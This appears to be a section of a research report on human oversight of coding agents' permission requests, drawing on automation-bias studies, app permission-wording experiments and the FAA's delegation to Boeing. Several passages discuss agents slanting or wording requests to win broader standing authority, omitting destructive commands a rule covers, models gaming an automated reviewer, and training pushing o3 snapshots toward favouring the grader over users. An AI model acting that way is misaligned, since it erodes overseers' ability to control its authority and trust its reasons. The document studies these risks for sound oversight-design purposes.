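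Developers who use an agent on their own code have both advantages, so there is reason to expect less bias from them than from Anthropic's testers. But someone can know a project well without knowing what a permission rule will match. Narrowing a suggested rule also takes extra work, which may discourage developers from doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work.

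### What pilots missed when they had to consent

In most of these experiments the machine gave advice and the person acted. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied an arrangement closer to a permission prompt, in which the machine proposes an action and needs the operator's consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent them clearances (instructions to change height, speed or route), and the pilots decided whether to let the automation carry them out.

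Every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot object or intervene. Some were conflicts of goals, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). The rest were conflicts of implementation, in which the clearance was reasonable but the automation would do less than the pilot expected, or more, or something different.

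The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They missed conflicts over implementation more often than conflicts over goals, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all the instruments, but look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works well if the system does too little, because the expected change is missing. But if the system does everything they expect and also something else, their checks all come out right and they can miss the extra action.

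Olson gives the example of a pilot who enters a new landing runway into the flight computer. Some computers then delete all the height restrictions for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will now approach from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the restrictions still apply. The pilot sees the new runway on the display, as expected, and often doesn't notice that the restrictions have gone.

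An overly broad allow rule has the same structure. When Codex offered a rule for `sed -i` along with a one-word edit, the user would naturally check whether the rule covered the edit, and it did. That check would not lead the user to think of the other files the rule covers. To find them, the user has to ask what else the rule would permit, and a prompt about a single edit gives them little reason to ask.

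People under time pressure are less likely to ask that question. Olson reports that people in a hurry use less of the available information and tend to settle on one strategy. In a simulator study he describes, pilots whose equipment loaded clearances into the flight computer for them knew less about the aircraft's current state than pilots without it, and were less likely to notice an impossible descent. Pre-drafted rules could have a similar effect, since a user who writes a rule by hand has to think about what it should match.

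Distrusting machines in general may not prevent automation bias. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), pilots with low trust in automation were poor at detecting conflicts, as were pilots with high trust in air traffic control. Perhaps some of the distrustful pilots knew too little about the automation to predict what it would do.

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study consented to single actions that they could still reverse in flight, so the study doesn't measure judgement about lasting authority. The pilots may also have done better than they would in everyday use, because every descent had something wrong with it.

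If consent works this badly, one alternative is to let people step in only when something goes wrong. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined this approach in air traffic control, using simulated incidents with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers. Controllers who wanted to step in early had trouble justifying it because there was not yet enough evidence of a problem. Those who waited had to take over when the situation was already deteriorating.

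### A result in favour of suggestion

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) provides rare experimental evidence that a machine should propose a change in its role and leave the decision to a person. Forty people with no previous experience did a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring gauges. The computer used their performance on the gauges as a measure of how busy they were, and timed changes in the division of work accordingly. In one trial the computer suggested automation, which took effect only if the person accepted it, and in the other it imposed the automation.

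During automated periods, people did better at the traffic task when the computer suggested the automation than when it imposed it. Clamann had expected that the extra work of answering suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence that it did. This result doesn't support Rouse's worry that a busy operator has no attention to spare for managing the automation.

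The result supports asking first, but it provides little evidence about whether people catch bad proposals. Clamann does not report how often people refused, and did not test harmful suggestions. The automation switched on and off with the workload, so nobody had to judge a lasting grant of authority. The comparison may also favour suggestion because, if people accepted automation only when they were ready for it, the automated periods in that trial would have come at better moments.

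### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become less able to check a system as they oversee it, or in their words that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that operators of automated plants lose practice at the tasks they must take over in an emergency. Loss of skill would be harder to fix than habituation, because a break can restore attention but not skill.

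Studies of long-term AI use report weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. Initial evidence from brain recordings indicates lower connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some also say they feel distant from the code they have to review.

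The claim about agents goes further than this evidence. Lower connectivity during one task does not show a lasting loss of ability, and a developer who takes shortcuts may still be able to do a thorough review. To show that oversight itself causes the damage, a study would have to follow the same people for months, plant harmful requests at intervals, and compare those people with others who kept working by hand.

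Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though this idea is more speculative. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. If this happened with permission rules, models would gradually learn to write proposals that inattentive people accept.

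They also consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people get worse at overseeing them.

A better version of the objection is that overseeing is a separate skill, which people practise whenever they oversee. A developer who has forgotten a language's syntax can still recognise that a command will wipe a production database. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which looks more like a change of method than a loss of ability. The medical studies also fit this view, since the most experienced doctors were best at resisting wrong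 advice.

Those doctors, though, presumably gained much of their experience by making diagnoses themselves. A programmer who has worked with agents from the start may never build the knowledge that lets a senior colleague see at once that something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for beginners and for experts working slightly outside their field. For an expert supervising familiar work, the case for a serious decline is still weak.

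### When the recommendation concerns the recommender's own authority

None of these experiments had a machine recommend a lasting increase in its own authority. How automation bias would affect a decision on such a recommendation can only be inferred, and the inferences don't all agree.

The consequences of a bad rule come later than those of a bad command. A user who accepts too broad a rule benefits immediately, because the prompts stop and the work continues, while the harm may come months later or never. Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they promptly found out it had been wrong. With a standing grant, the early feedback would usually suggest that accepting was right, even when it wasn't.

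After accepting a rule, the user also sees fewer prompts and so has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Accepting a bad rule is a single error of commission, but it creates many opportunities for errors of omission, because the user may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing needs attention. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid did not announce, even though the gauges were in front of them.

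An agent that recommends more authority for itself can also do more if the user accepts the rule it proposes, whereas Skitka's automated aid had the same role whatever the students did. This might make people more careful, as they might be with a salesman's advice. But the request usually looks like an offer to save the user trouble, so they may not notice that the agent would gain authority, and may not discount its advice.

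Even users who notice a pattern of bad advice may misjudge the reason for it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose adviser was consistently wrong rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. They gave honest error 5.7 and the true explanation, that somebody had instructed the adviser to argue for wrong answers, 5.9. The distinction matters more for a standing grant than for a single command. An agent that drafts broad rules by mistake may be safe enough with a narrower rule, but a user should take permissions away from an agent that is working against them.

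## How the wording of a request changes the answer

A coding agent that proposes a permission rule also writes part of the request. In Codex, the model gives its reason for the request, usually chooses how broad the rule is, and influences when the prompt appears. OpenAI controls the button labels and the default answer. Statements in the prompt about risk or convenience could come from either the model or OpenAI.

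The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from phones and web browsers. An app or website has to ask before it uses someone's location or camera, and its developer often writes the explanation. These permissions usually last until the user withdraws them, so they are more like allow rules than one-off approvals.

### Requests with and without a reason

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days. An app that participants installed on their own phones recorded their decisions. They refused 7.1% of permission requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. Explanations were still associated with fewer refusals after the researchers adjusted for the type of permission and for differences between users and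 between apps.

Developers decided which requests to explain, so this wasn't an experiment. The count also leaves out some refusals. Many apps explain the request in their own dialog, and if the user taps "Not Now" there, the app may never make the official request. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals and left them out of the 7.1%. Including them all would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%, nearly twice the rate for unexplained ones. That figure is rough, partly because some of the 540 refusals were of requests from web pages in a browser, but the correction is so large that the study can't show whether explanations make people refuse less.

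Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees an explanation. Tan and colleagues (2014) showed people permission requests from iPhone apps. Xu's course presentation on the study, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, reports that 568 participants approved 74% of requests with a reason and 66% of those without. Tan and colleagues also tested 14 reasons for a fictional party-planning app and found no significant difference in approval between them.

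Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, found a larger effect. Each of their 473 participants tried four interactive app mock-ups, which asked for permission with or without a rationale, either at launch or when the participant used the relevant feature. A rationale multiplied the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by 2.73. Participants approved about 74% of requests made at launch without a rationale, and 92% of those made with one when they used the feature.

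The largest experiment found that the reason an app gave for requesting location had no significant effect on whether people refused. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app. The wallpaper app did not need location data. Participants refused its request 40.9% of the time when it gave no reason, 43.8% when it gave a carefully written one, 43.9% when it gave an uninformative one and 42.1% when it mentioned advertising. Only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen, or recall that there was none, and reasons had no significant effect even among them.

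The design of the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Tan et al. and Elbitar et al. showed each person some requests with a reason and some without, which could have drawn attention to the difference. In Berke and Johnson's experiment, the control group never saw a reason and the other groups always did. The reasons in that experiment also appeared inside the permission prompt, while the 2021 mock-ups put them in a separate dialog that came first and was harder to miss. A coding agent's reason normally appears inside the prompt, next to a command that users also have to read, so many users may skip it.

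### What the reason says

In a later experiment, described in *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) built 320 different requests from interchangeable phrases and showed four to each of 960 participants. Every request gave some reason. The plainest were similar to "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly."

The table shows what happened when a request departed from this plain form. The approval rates are the odds for a typical participant, converted into percentages, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

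| Change to the plain request | Odds ratio for approval | Approval rate | Change in feeling informed (7-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 64% | 0 |
| Promises not to collect or transfer personal data | 1.43* | 72% | +0.24* |
| Mentions that the user can change the permission later | 1.28* | 69% | +0.06 |
| Names a specific purpose, such as scanning documents | 1.12 | 66% | +0.16* |
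| Refers to a privacy policy | 1.07 | 65% | +0.11* |
| Describes what the permission enables, not what refusal prevents | 1.03 | 64% | −0.02 |
| Begins "We would like" | 0.71* | 56% | +0.06 |

Naming a specific purpose had no clear effect on approval, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the content of a reason hardly mattered. The promise about personal data had the largest positive effect, although participants could not check it. A coding agent could easily write a similar reassurance, such as "these commands only read files". Even a sincere reassurance might turn out wrong for later commands.

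These effects are modest. The wording, participants' privacy concerns and their past experience together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in decisions. But an eight-point rise in approval would matter to a company with millions of users, or to an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

Readers may also be mistaken about who is giving the reason. In the 2021 experiment, 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the rationale, when it came from the app's developer. A coding agent's user could easily make the same mistake, since the model's reason appears in a prompt that OpenAI or Anthropic designed. The user might then read the model's argument for gaining authority as a neutral description from the software that enforces the limits.

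Data from Google's Chrome browser suggest much larger effects. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compared approval rates across 2,675 web pages. Approval was 18 percentage points higher on pages with an enthusiastic explanation than on pages with none, and 8 points higher on pages with a neutral one. In a separate analysis of page designs, approval was 41 points higher when an overlay covered the page before or during the browser's prompt. Approval was 9 points lower when a site offered an alternative, such as typing in an address instead of sharing a location.

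Much of this could be due to the sites rather than their wording. People may approve a video-calling site's request for the camera because they want to make a call, whatever the site says. The Chrome data also leave out anyone who declined in the site's own dialog and so never saw the browser's prompt. The Android field study has the same gap. The researchers call for a controlled experiment. For now, the 960-person experiment is a better guide to the effect of wording, though its participants only imagined using the apps.

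### When the request comes and what it offers

People are more likely to approve a permission request that comes up while they are doing something that needs the permission. In the 2021 experiment, asking at the moment of use multiplied the odds of approval by 1.48 compared with asking at launch. Coding agents usually ask at the moment of use, while a task is stalled. Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` is an exception, since the user runs it when no task is stalled.

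Warning people in advance may have a similar effect. Participants in the Android field study refused 26.9% of the requests that surprised them, but only 12.2% of those they expected. So an agent that mentions in its plan that it will need network access may be refused less often when it asks. The warning also gives the user more time to think about the request, so it isn't necessarily manipulative.

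The scope of the offer matters at least as much. Android 10 gave people the option to share their location only while using an app, and about two thirds of those who granted location access chose that option. Android 10 users refused about as often as people with older versions (17% versus 15%), so the main change was that many of them granted less access. Across all versions, participants said after 24% of their approvals that they would have preferred to give permission temporarily.

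Berke and Johnson found that people could choose sensibly between two levels of access when they saw both. Among those who shared their location at all, 91% gave the ride-hailing app their precise location, but 71% gave the news app only an approximate one. A yes-or-no question tends to produce broader consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, in which more people accepted tracking when they faced a simple choice than when they had to allow it piece by piece.

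A coding agent's permission prompt typically offers one rule to accept or reject. The rule the agent chooses therefore probably influences the answer more than the adjectives it uses, much as Romer and Rosenthal's theory of take-it-or-leave-it proposals would predict.

### Button labels and defaults

In *Trained to accept*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests, and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. People were more likely to consent when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell think that years of clicking through such agreements had trained them to accept.

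This agrees with the result for "We would like" in the 960-person experiment, whose authors suspect that the phrase made granting permission sound optional. "Please allow" had no clear effect in that experiment, so courtesy alone is probably not the cause. It seems more likely that people refuse more often when the wording reminds them that they can. If so, labeling the button on a permission prompt "Continue" would get more approvals than "Allow", although it would be less clear to users what they were agreeing to.

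Highlighting an answer can also change what people choose. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, gave 150 students a cookie dialog with or without a highlighted "select all" button. The button accepted every use of their data, whichever boxes they had ticked. Students who saw it accepted more uses, were worse at recalling what they had accepted, and were more likely to regret it when reminded. Whether the dialog listed one use or three made no significant difference.

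Berke and Johnson cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues to support the broader claim that consumers tend to keep preselected options. In a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the preselected option is the answer chosen by pressing Enter. A user who presses Enter out of habit would approve only a single command if the default were "yes", but would accept a lasting rule if that were the default.

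The effort needed to reach an alternative also matters. In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) randomised cookie banners in a field experiment and found that putting options behind extra clicks strongly influenced people's choices. Even without such obstacles, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Narrowing a coding agent's rule by hand usually takes much more effort than an extra click.

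Many developers already design requests to favour approval. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel examined 428 screens on which popular Android apps explained their requests. Just over half had only one button, which usually led to the official prompt. On 19% of the screens, the button to proceed stood out more than the button to decline.

### One rule in three wordings

Suppose a coding agent needs to run `git log`, which displays a project's history, and proposes a rule that would cover every `git` command. The same proposal could take at least three forms:

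| Form | Text of the request |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | Allow all commands that begin with `git` to run without asking? The current command is `git log`. |
| Stresses saved interruptions | Allow `git` commands, so that work can continue without interrupting you again? |
| Stresses newly permitted commands | Allow all `git` commands to run without asking? These include `git reset --hard`, which can discard recent edits, and `git push --force`, which can overwrite the team's shared copy. |

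The second form gives a reason and the first doesn't, so the 2021 experiment would predict more approvals for the second, while Berke and Johnson's would predict no difference. In the Chrome data, pages that described the advantages of approving had slightly lower approval rates, though the difference could be chance, so the data give little support to an appeal to benefits. But a developer who has just answered the same prompt six times may value fewer interruptions far more than most website visitors value news updates.

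The second form leaves out that the rule covers all `git` commands, and this omission may have more effect than what the form adds. The user would have to know git well to think of the destructive commands. Claude Code's label, "Yes, and don't ask again for", also puts the benefit of fewer interruptions first, although it then shows the rule.

Evidence on warnings gives some reason to doubt that the third form would make people more careful. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg found that Android's permission requests were ineffective even with an added text warning. An app's download count strongly affected whether participants installed it. Berke and Johnson's participants didn't react when the wallpaper app mentioned advertising.

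However, the third form names two specific commands rather than giving a general warning. The user may not have realised they were permitting these commands, and can picture the consequence of each. The fuller prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study also supplied specific facts, and the volunteers who saw it refused more of the unsafe actions. The third form would probably lead to more refusals than the neutral one among people who read it, but most users might not read it.

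An agent could make any of the three more persuasive by adding "You can remove this rule at any time." In the 960-person experiment, a similar sentence raised approval from about 64% to 69%. The added sentence would be true, but it could still mislead people about how likely they are to remove the rule. In the Android field study, only about 3% of all recorded decisions were withdrawals of a permission the user had granted earlier.

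These predictions all come from experiments on requests by apps and websites. None of the experiments varied the wording of an AI agent's request for standing authority, so they can't show how large the differences between the three forms would be. The effects could be smaller for developers, who know more about commands than most people know about location data. They could also be larger, because a language model can fit its reasons to the task and to what a particular user has said, whereas an app shows everyone much the same text. An experiment on the three forms would need to include both reasonable and excessive rules, or it would measure only how often people say yes.

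### Informing and persuading

When a rationale raises approval, the increase may be appropriate. A user who doesn't understand why an agent needs the network has good reason to approve after learning that the tests download sample data. Elbitar and colleagues recommended in 2021 that developers always give a rationale, partly because participants felt better informed with one.

The trouble is that the approval rate is the same whether a rationale informs people or misleads them. In this made-up example, a user considers 90 rules that the work needs and 10 that are too broad:

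| Rationale | Needed rules approved | Excessive rules approved | Overall approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 85% |
| Informative | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% |
| Merely persuasive | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% |

Both rationales raise the approval rate by five points. The first cuts the number of excessive rules from five to two, while the second doubles it.

Few of the permission studies measured anything that could distinguish these cases. The Android field study recorded what people decided and how comfortable they felt, but not whether the app deserved the permission. The Chrome study added ratings of annoyance and of how easy the decision was. People found the decision harder when a site showed its own dialog before the browser's prompt, which is some evidence against such explanations.

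The 2021 and 2025 experiments asked people how informed, satisfied and in control they felt, but people can feel informed without being informed. In the 960-person experiment, readers felt better informed after seeing a sentence that referred them to a privacy policy, although it told them nothing about the permission and didn't include a link. In the 2021 experiment, participants correctly recalled at least part of the rationale in only 49% of their answers.

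Machuletz and Böhme came closer to measuring correct decisions by measuring recall and regret. The highlighted button led students to accept more but left them less happy with the result, so it's hard to argue that it helped them get what they wanted. Berke and Johnson came closest, because they chose apps with different needs for location data. By that standard, the reasons neither helped nor harmed. A good reason for the ride-hailing app did not noticeably increase approval, which was already almost universal, and an admission about advertising did not make people more likely to refuse the wallpaper app.

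In principle, a truthful, specific rationale should help a user who reads it. But the evidence that rationales increase approval is stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions. A developer who tests different wordings and keeps the one that gets the most approvals can't tell whether it improves users' decisions or only makes them more likely to approve.

### Does an agent have reason to slant its request?

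App developers have an obvious motive, because they often make money from the data. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps by Liu and colleagues, who found that fewer than a quarter explained their permission requests and that a significant share of the explanations stated the wrong purpose. Some of these were probably honest mistakes, since developers don't always know what the code they borrow does.

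A language model's training may give it an incentive comparable to that of a company that sells advertising. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI optimises the main Codex agent to complete the user's task, and that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the automated reviewer that can decide on its requests, and stops a run after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often such attempts occur. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

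*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) provides some evidence that training can push a model in this direction. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model during a training run that had no safety training. They taught each snapshot that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things. Later snapshots favoured the grader more than earlier ones did.

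Training would teach a model to slant its permission requests only if the model asked for permission during training, the answer depended on how it asked, and the grader rewarded the finished task regardless of how broad the permission was. Training would then reinforce whatever wording won approval, even if the model had no intention to deceive. If the training environment approved every request, the wording would not affect the reward. If the grader marked down broad requests, the model would learn to ask for less. The incentive therefore depends heavily on details of training that companies rarely publish.

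The incentive is also not proof that agents ask for more than they need. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often took actions their users had not authorised, but did not count excessive requests. One of the faults Hurd fixed in Codex was nearly the opposite of asking for too much, since the model suggested rules that didn't even cover the command on the screen.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the agent tasks whose minimum permissions they know and comparing those with the permissions it requests. They could then check whether the agent's stated reasons mention the extra commands each rule would allow. With Codex, they would have to run the test with and without OpenAI's instruction to choose reusable rules. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a broad request came from the model's training or from the instruction.

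## How organisations extend authority to those who ask for it

Organisations decided whether to give people more authority long before software agents existed. Their decisions can stay in force for years, so they are a better guide to standing grants than most studies of permission prompts. Four cases are useful here. In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer certifies much of its own work on the regulator's behalf. Hospitals let trainee doctors treat patients with less and less supervision. The European Commission can propose measures for which the EU's treaties provide no specific power. In Pakistan, an experiment moved authority from monitors to the purchasing officers they checked, which makes it possible to estimate what is lost by withholding authority.

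### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Every new American aircraft design needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in industry do some of the checking on its behalf. Under the current scheme, which it created in 2005 and completed in 2009, it authorises whole companies. Boeing, one of these companies, appoints some of its employees as authorised representatives. They decide for the FAA whether a design meets the rules, while Boeing pays and supervises them.

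Regulators have good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know its products in more detail than a regulator can, and aviation authorities outside the US also delegate. US airlines had just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated more of the aircraft's certification to Boeing over time. Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote the report after two MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing (32%). By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%).

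That share was not unusual, since four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. The kind of work the FAA delegated matters more than the amount. The FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents for a new piece of flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), but later delegated those too. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input, and did so repeatedly in both crashes.

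Others besides Boeing wanted the FAA to delegate more. In May 2012, a committee co-chaired by the FAA and Boeing recommended that the FAA expand the scheme and use it fully. Part of the purpose was to help the FAA manage its workload, according to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2015). In its own account of the system, the FAA points out that Congress also pushed for more delegation. The FAA therefore had its own reasons to agree to it, much like a developer who is tired of permission prompts.

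### What the FAA could see

In October 2019, an international review team counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, responsible for about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff.

The FAA had also given up direct contact with some of the people who knew most. It used to appoint representatives individually, and each had a contact at the FAA. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. This was partly meant to reduce the number of questions that reached the specialists, and it did, but the specialists also learned less.

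In 2013, a Boeing representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. Boeing's lawyers later stressed that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, the record shows the name was for internal use. Boeing was therefore writing the description the FAA would use to decide how closely to examine the system, much as a coding agent writes the reason for its own request.

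In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could also act at lower speeds, in normal flight. Boeing did not update the certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw it. FAA test pilots knew about the change because it affected their flights, but they didn't tell other offices. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this too, but none of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

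DOT OIG concluded in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the inspector general on how the process still failed. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes from earlier models, and because Boeing didn't list MCAS as one, the FAA didn't focus on it.

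The FAA had the legal power to examine anything it liked, and it completed every step of the approval process. But Boeing, which wanted the approval, also decided what deserved attention. This seems the most useful finding for anyone designing a permission prompt. After the first crash, FAA staff wrote in a report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from what Boeing had supplied. Their managers were still reviewing that report when the second aircraft crashed.

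### When specialists refused

Some FAA specialists refused Boeing's proposals, but their managers overruled them. On the MAX, fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. At least six specialists would not accept the FAA's plan to approve the design unchanged. An expert panel and a review board sided with them, but the responsible manager closed the issue in Boeing's favour. The committee counted 18 FAA officials who had recommended the opposite.

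Another dispute concerned a different Boeing aircraft, the 787. Copper foil protected its wings from lightning, but Boeing stopped fitting the foil and made about 40 sets of wings without it before it had FAA approval for the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

Neither dispute was related to the MAX crashes, and specialists can be too cautious. The committee was looking for failures, so its examples don't show how often managers overruled refusals. But the foil case shows how a proposer can make refusal harder. Once the wings existed, rejecting the design also meant rejecting finished parts, which left the FAA with a worse fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's sense.

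In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff answered that survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

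The FAA could remove an individual representative for poor work, but it rarely did. In one case, it first had concerns about an engineer in 1997 but took more than three years to end his appointment. He then took the FAA to court and lost in 2003.

### Taking authority back, and returning it

After the crashes, the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, and Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without one. From November 2019, only FAA employees could issue them for the MAX. In February 2022, the FAA withdrew the same authority for the 787 because of production problems.

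In December 2020, Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on representatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The same law gave the FAA direct approval of each representative, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports. Direct approval gave the FAA a source of information that Boeing did not control. HeraldNet reports that when FAA staff interviewed people Boeing had appointed after a wave of early retirements, they found that many lacked the necessary expertise.

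In August 2023, officials at the FAA, the body that would have to confirm the change, started a request to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted it thought Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved over more than 900 inspections. The inspector general's auditors analysed that official's own data on the 737 and found no such improvement. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that the average number of problems per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the whole period from December 2020 to July 2023, though inspectors may have become better at finding problems. For the 787, the FAA had done only three inspections.

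The auditors asked the FAA for its criteria for returning authority. The FAA said it had criteria but could not produce them. The managers behind the request also didn't know that colleagues were investigating claims of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. Of 34 such claims the auditors reviewed, 15 had been open for more than a year.

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024. A photograph from the factory showed the panel in place with bolts missing. Nobody can say whether the FAA would otherwise have approved the request, but it had no written standard that would have prevented approval.

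The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its own rules required 54, so the problem was not a lack of checks. Inspectors largely chose what to look at, often picked processes they already knew, and seldom came outside the weekday first shift. More than 45% of their findings concerned two of the 15 parts of Boeing's quality system. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 known violations. The number of audits, like the number of permission prompts, is a poor guide to the share of problems detected.

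The managers who wanted to return authority had one good argument. Boeing had made changes to protect its representatives from pressure, but the FAA couldn't tell whether the changes worked until the representatives did inspections again. Coding agents can face the same problem if they aren't allowed to run tests.

The FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2026) then returned full authority to Boeing from 20 July 2026, after the two sets of inspections had produced comparable findings for eight months.

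This comparison is much better evidence than an official's impression of progress. Both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a careless group should have found noticeably fewer problems. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff, and they may become less thorough now that the comparison is over. The method also can't reveal defects that both groups miss. The FAA's announcement gives no counts, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 24 November 2026) reported that the inspector general was again examining the FAA's oversight of manufacturers and suppliers.

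### Doctors in training

Hospitals extend authority in smaller steps. In *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005), the Dutch educationalist Olle ten Cate proposed dividing medical work into entrustable professional activities. Each is a distinct piece of work, such as admitting a patient to a ward, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown the necessary competence. The usual scale has five levels:

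1. The trainee only observes.
2. The trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee works alone, but a supervisor can come quickly.
4. The trainee works without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another, and the Digital Apprentice treats an agent's skills the same way. During a shift, supervisors decide whether a trainee may handle a particular patient, which is a one-off approval. Less often, the training programme decides that the trainee may do that kind of work from now on, which is a standing grant. In American specialist training, a clinical competency committee reviews each trainee's record and advises the programme director, who makes the final decision. The trainee may ask for more independence, but the question often comes up on the training timetable before the trainee asks.

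The committee can draw on direct observation by several supervisors, exam results and reports from colleagues. The trainee has some influence over this evidence but doesn't control most of it. *Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) found that trainees considered how asking for help would affect their reputation. A supervisor who rarely hears such requests may think a trainee is competent when the trainee is hiding uncertainty.

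A supervisor can refuse a trainee more independence by staying in the room for longer, but failing a trainee outright is harder. In *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005) report that clinical supervisors passed trainees they had doubts about, often because they lacked written evidence, expected an appeal, or had no remedial training to offer. If a trainee struggles, the supervisor can return to closer supervision the same day. Once a doctor has qualified, a hospital or licensing board usually has to follow a formal process to withdraw authority.

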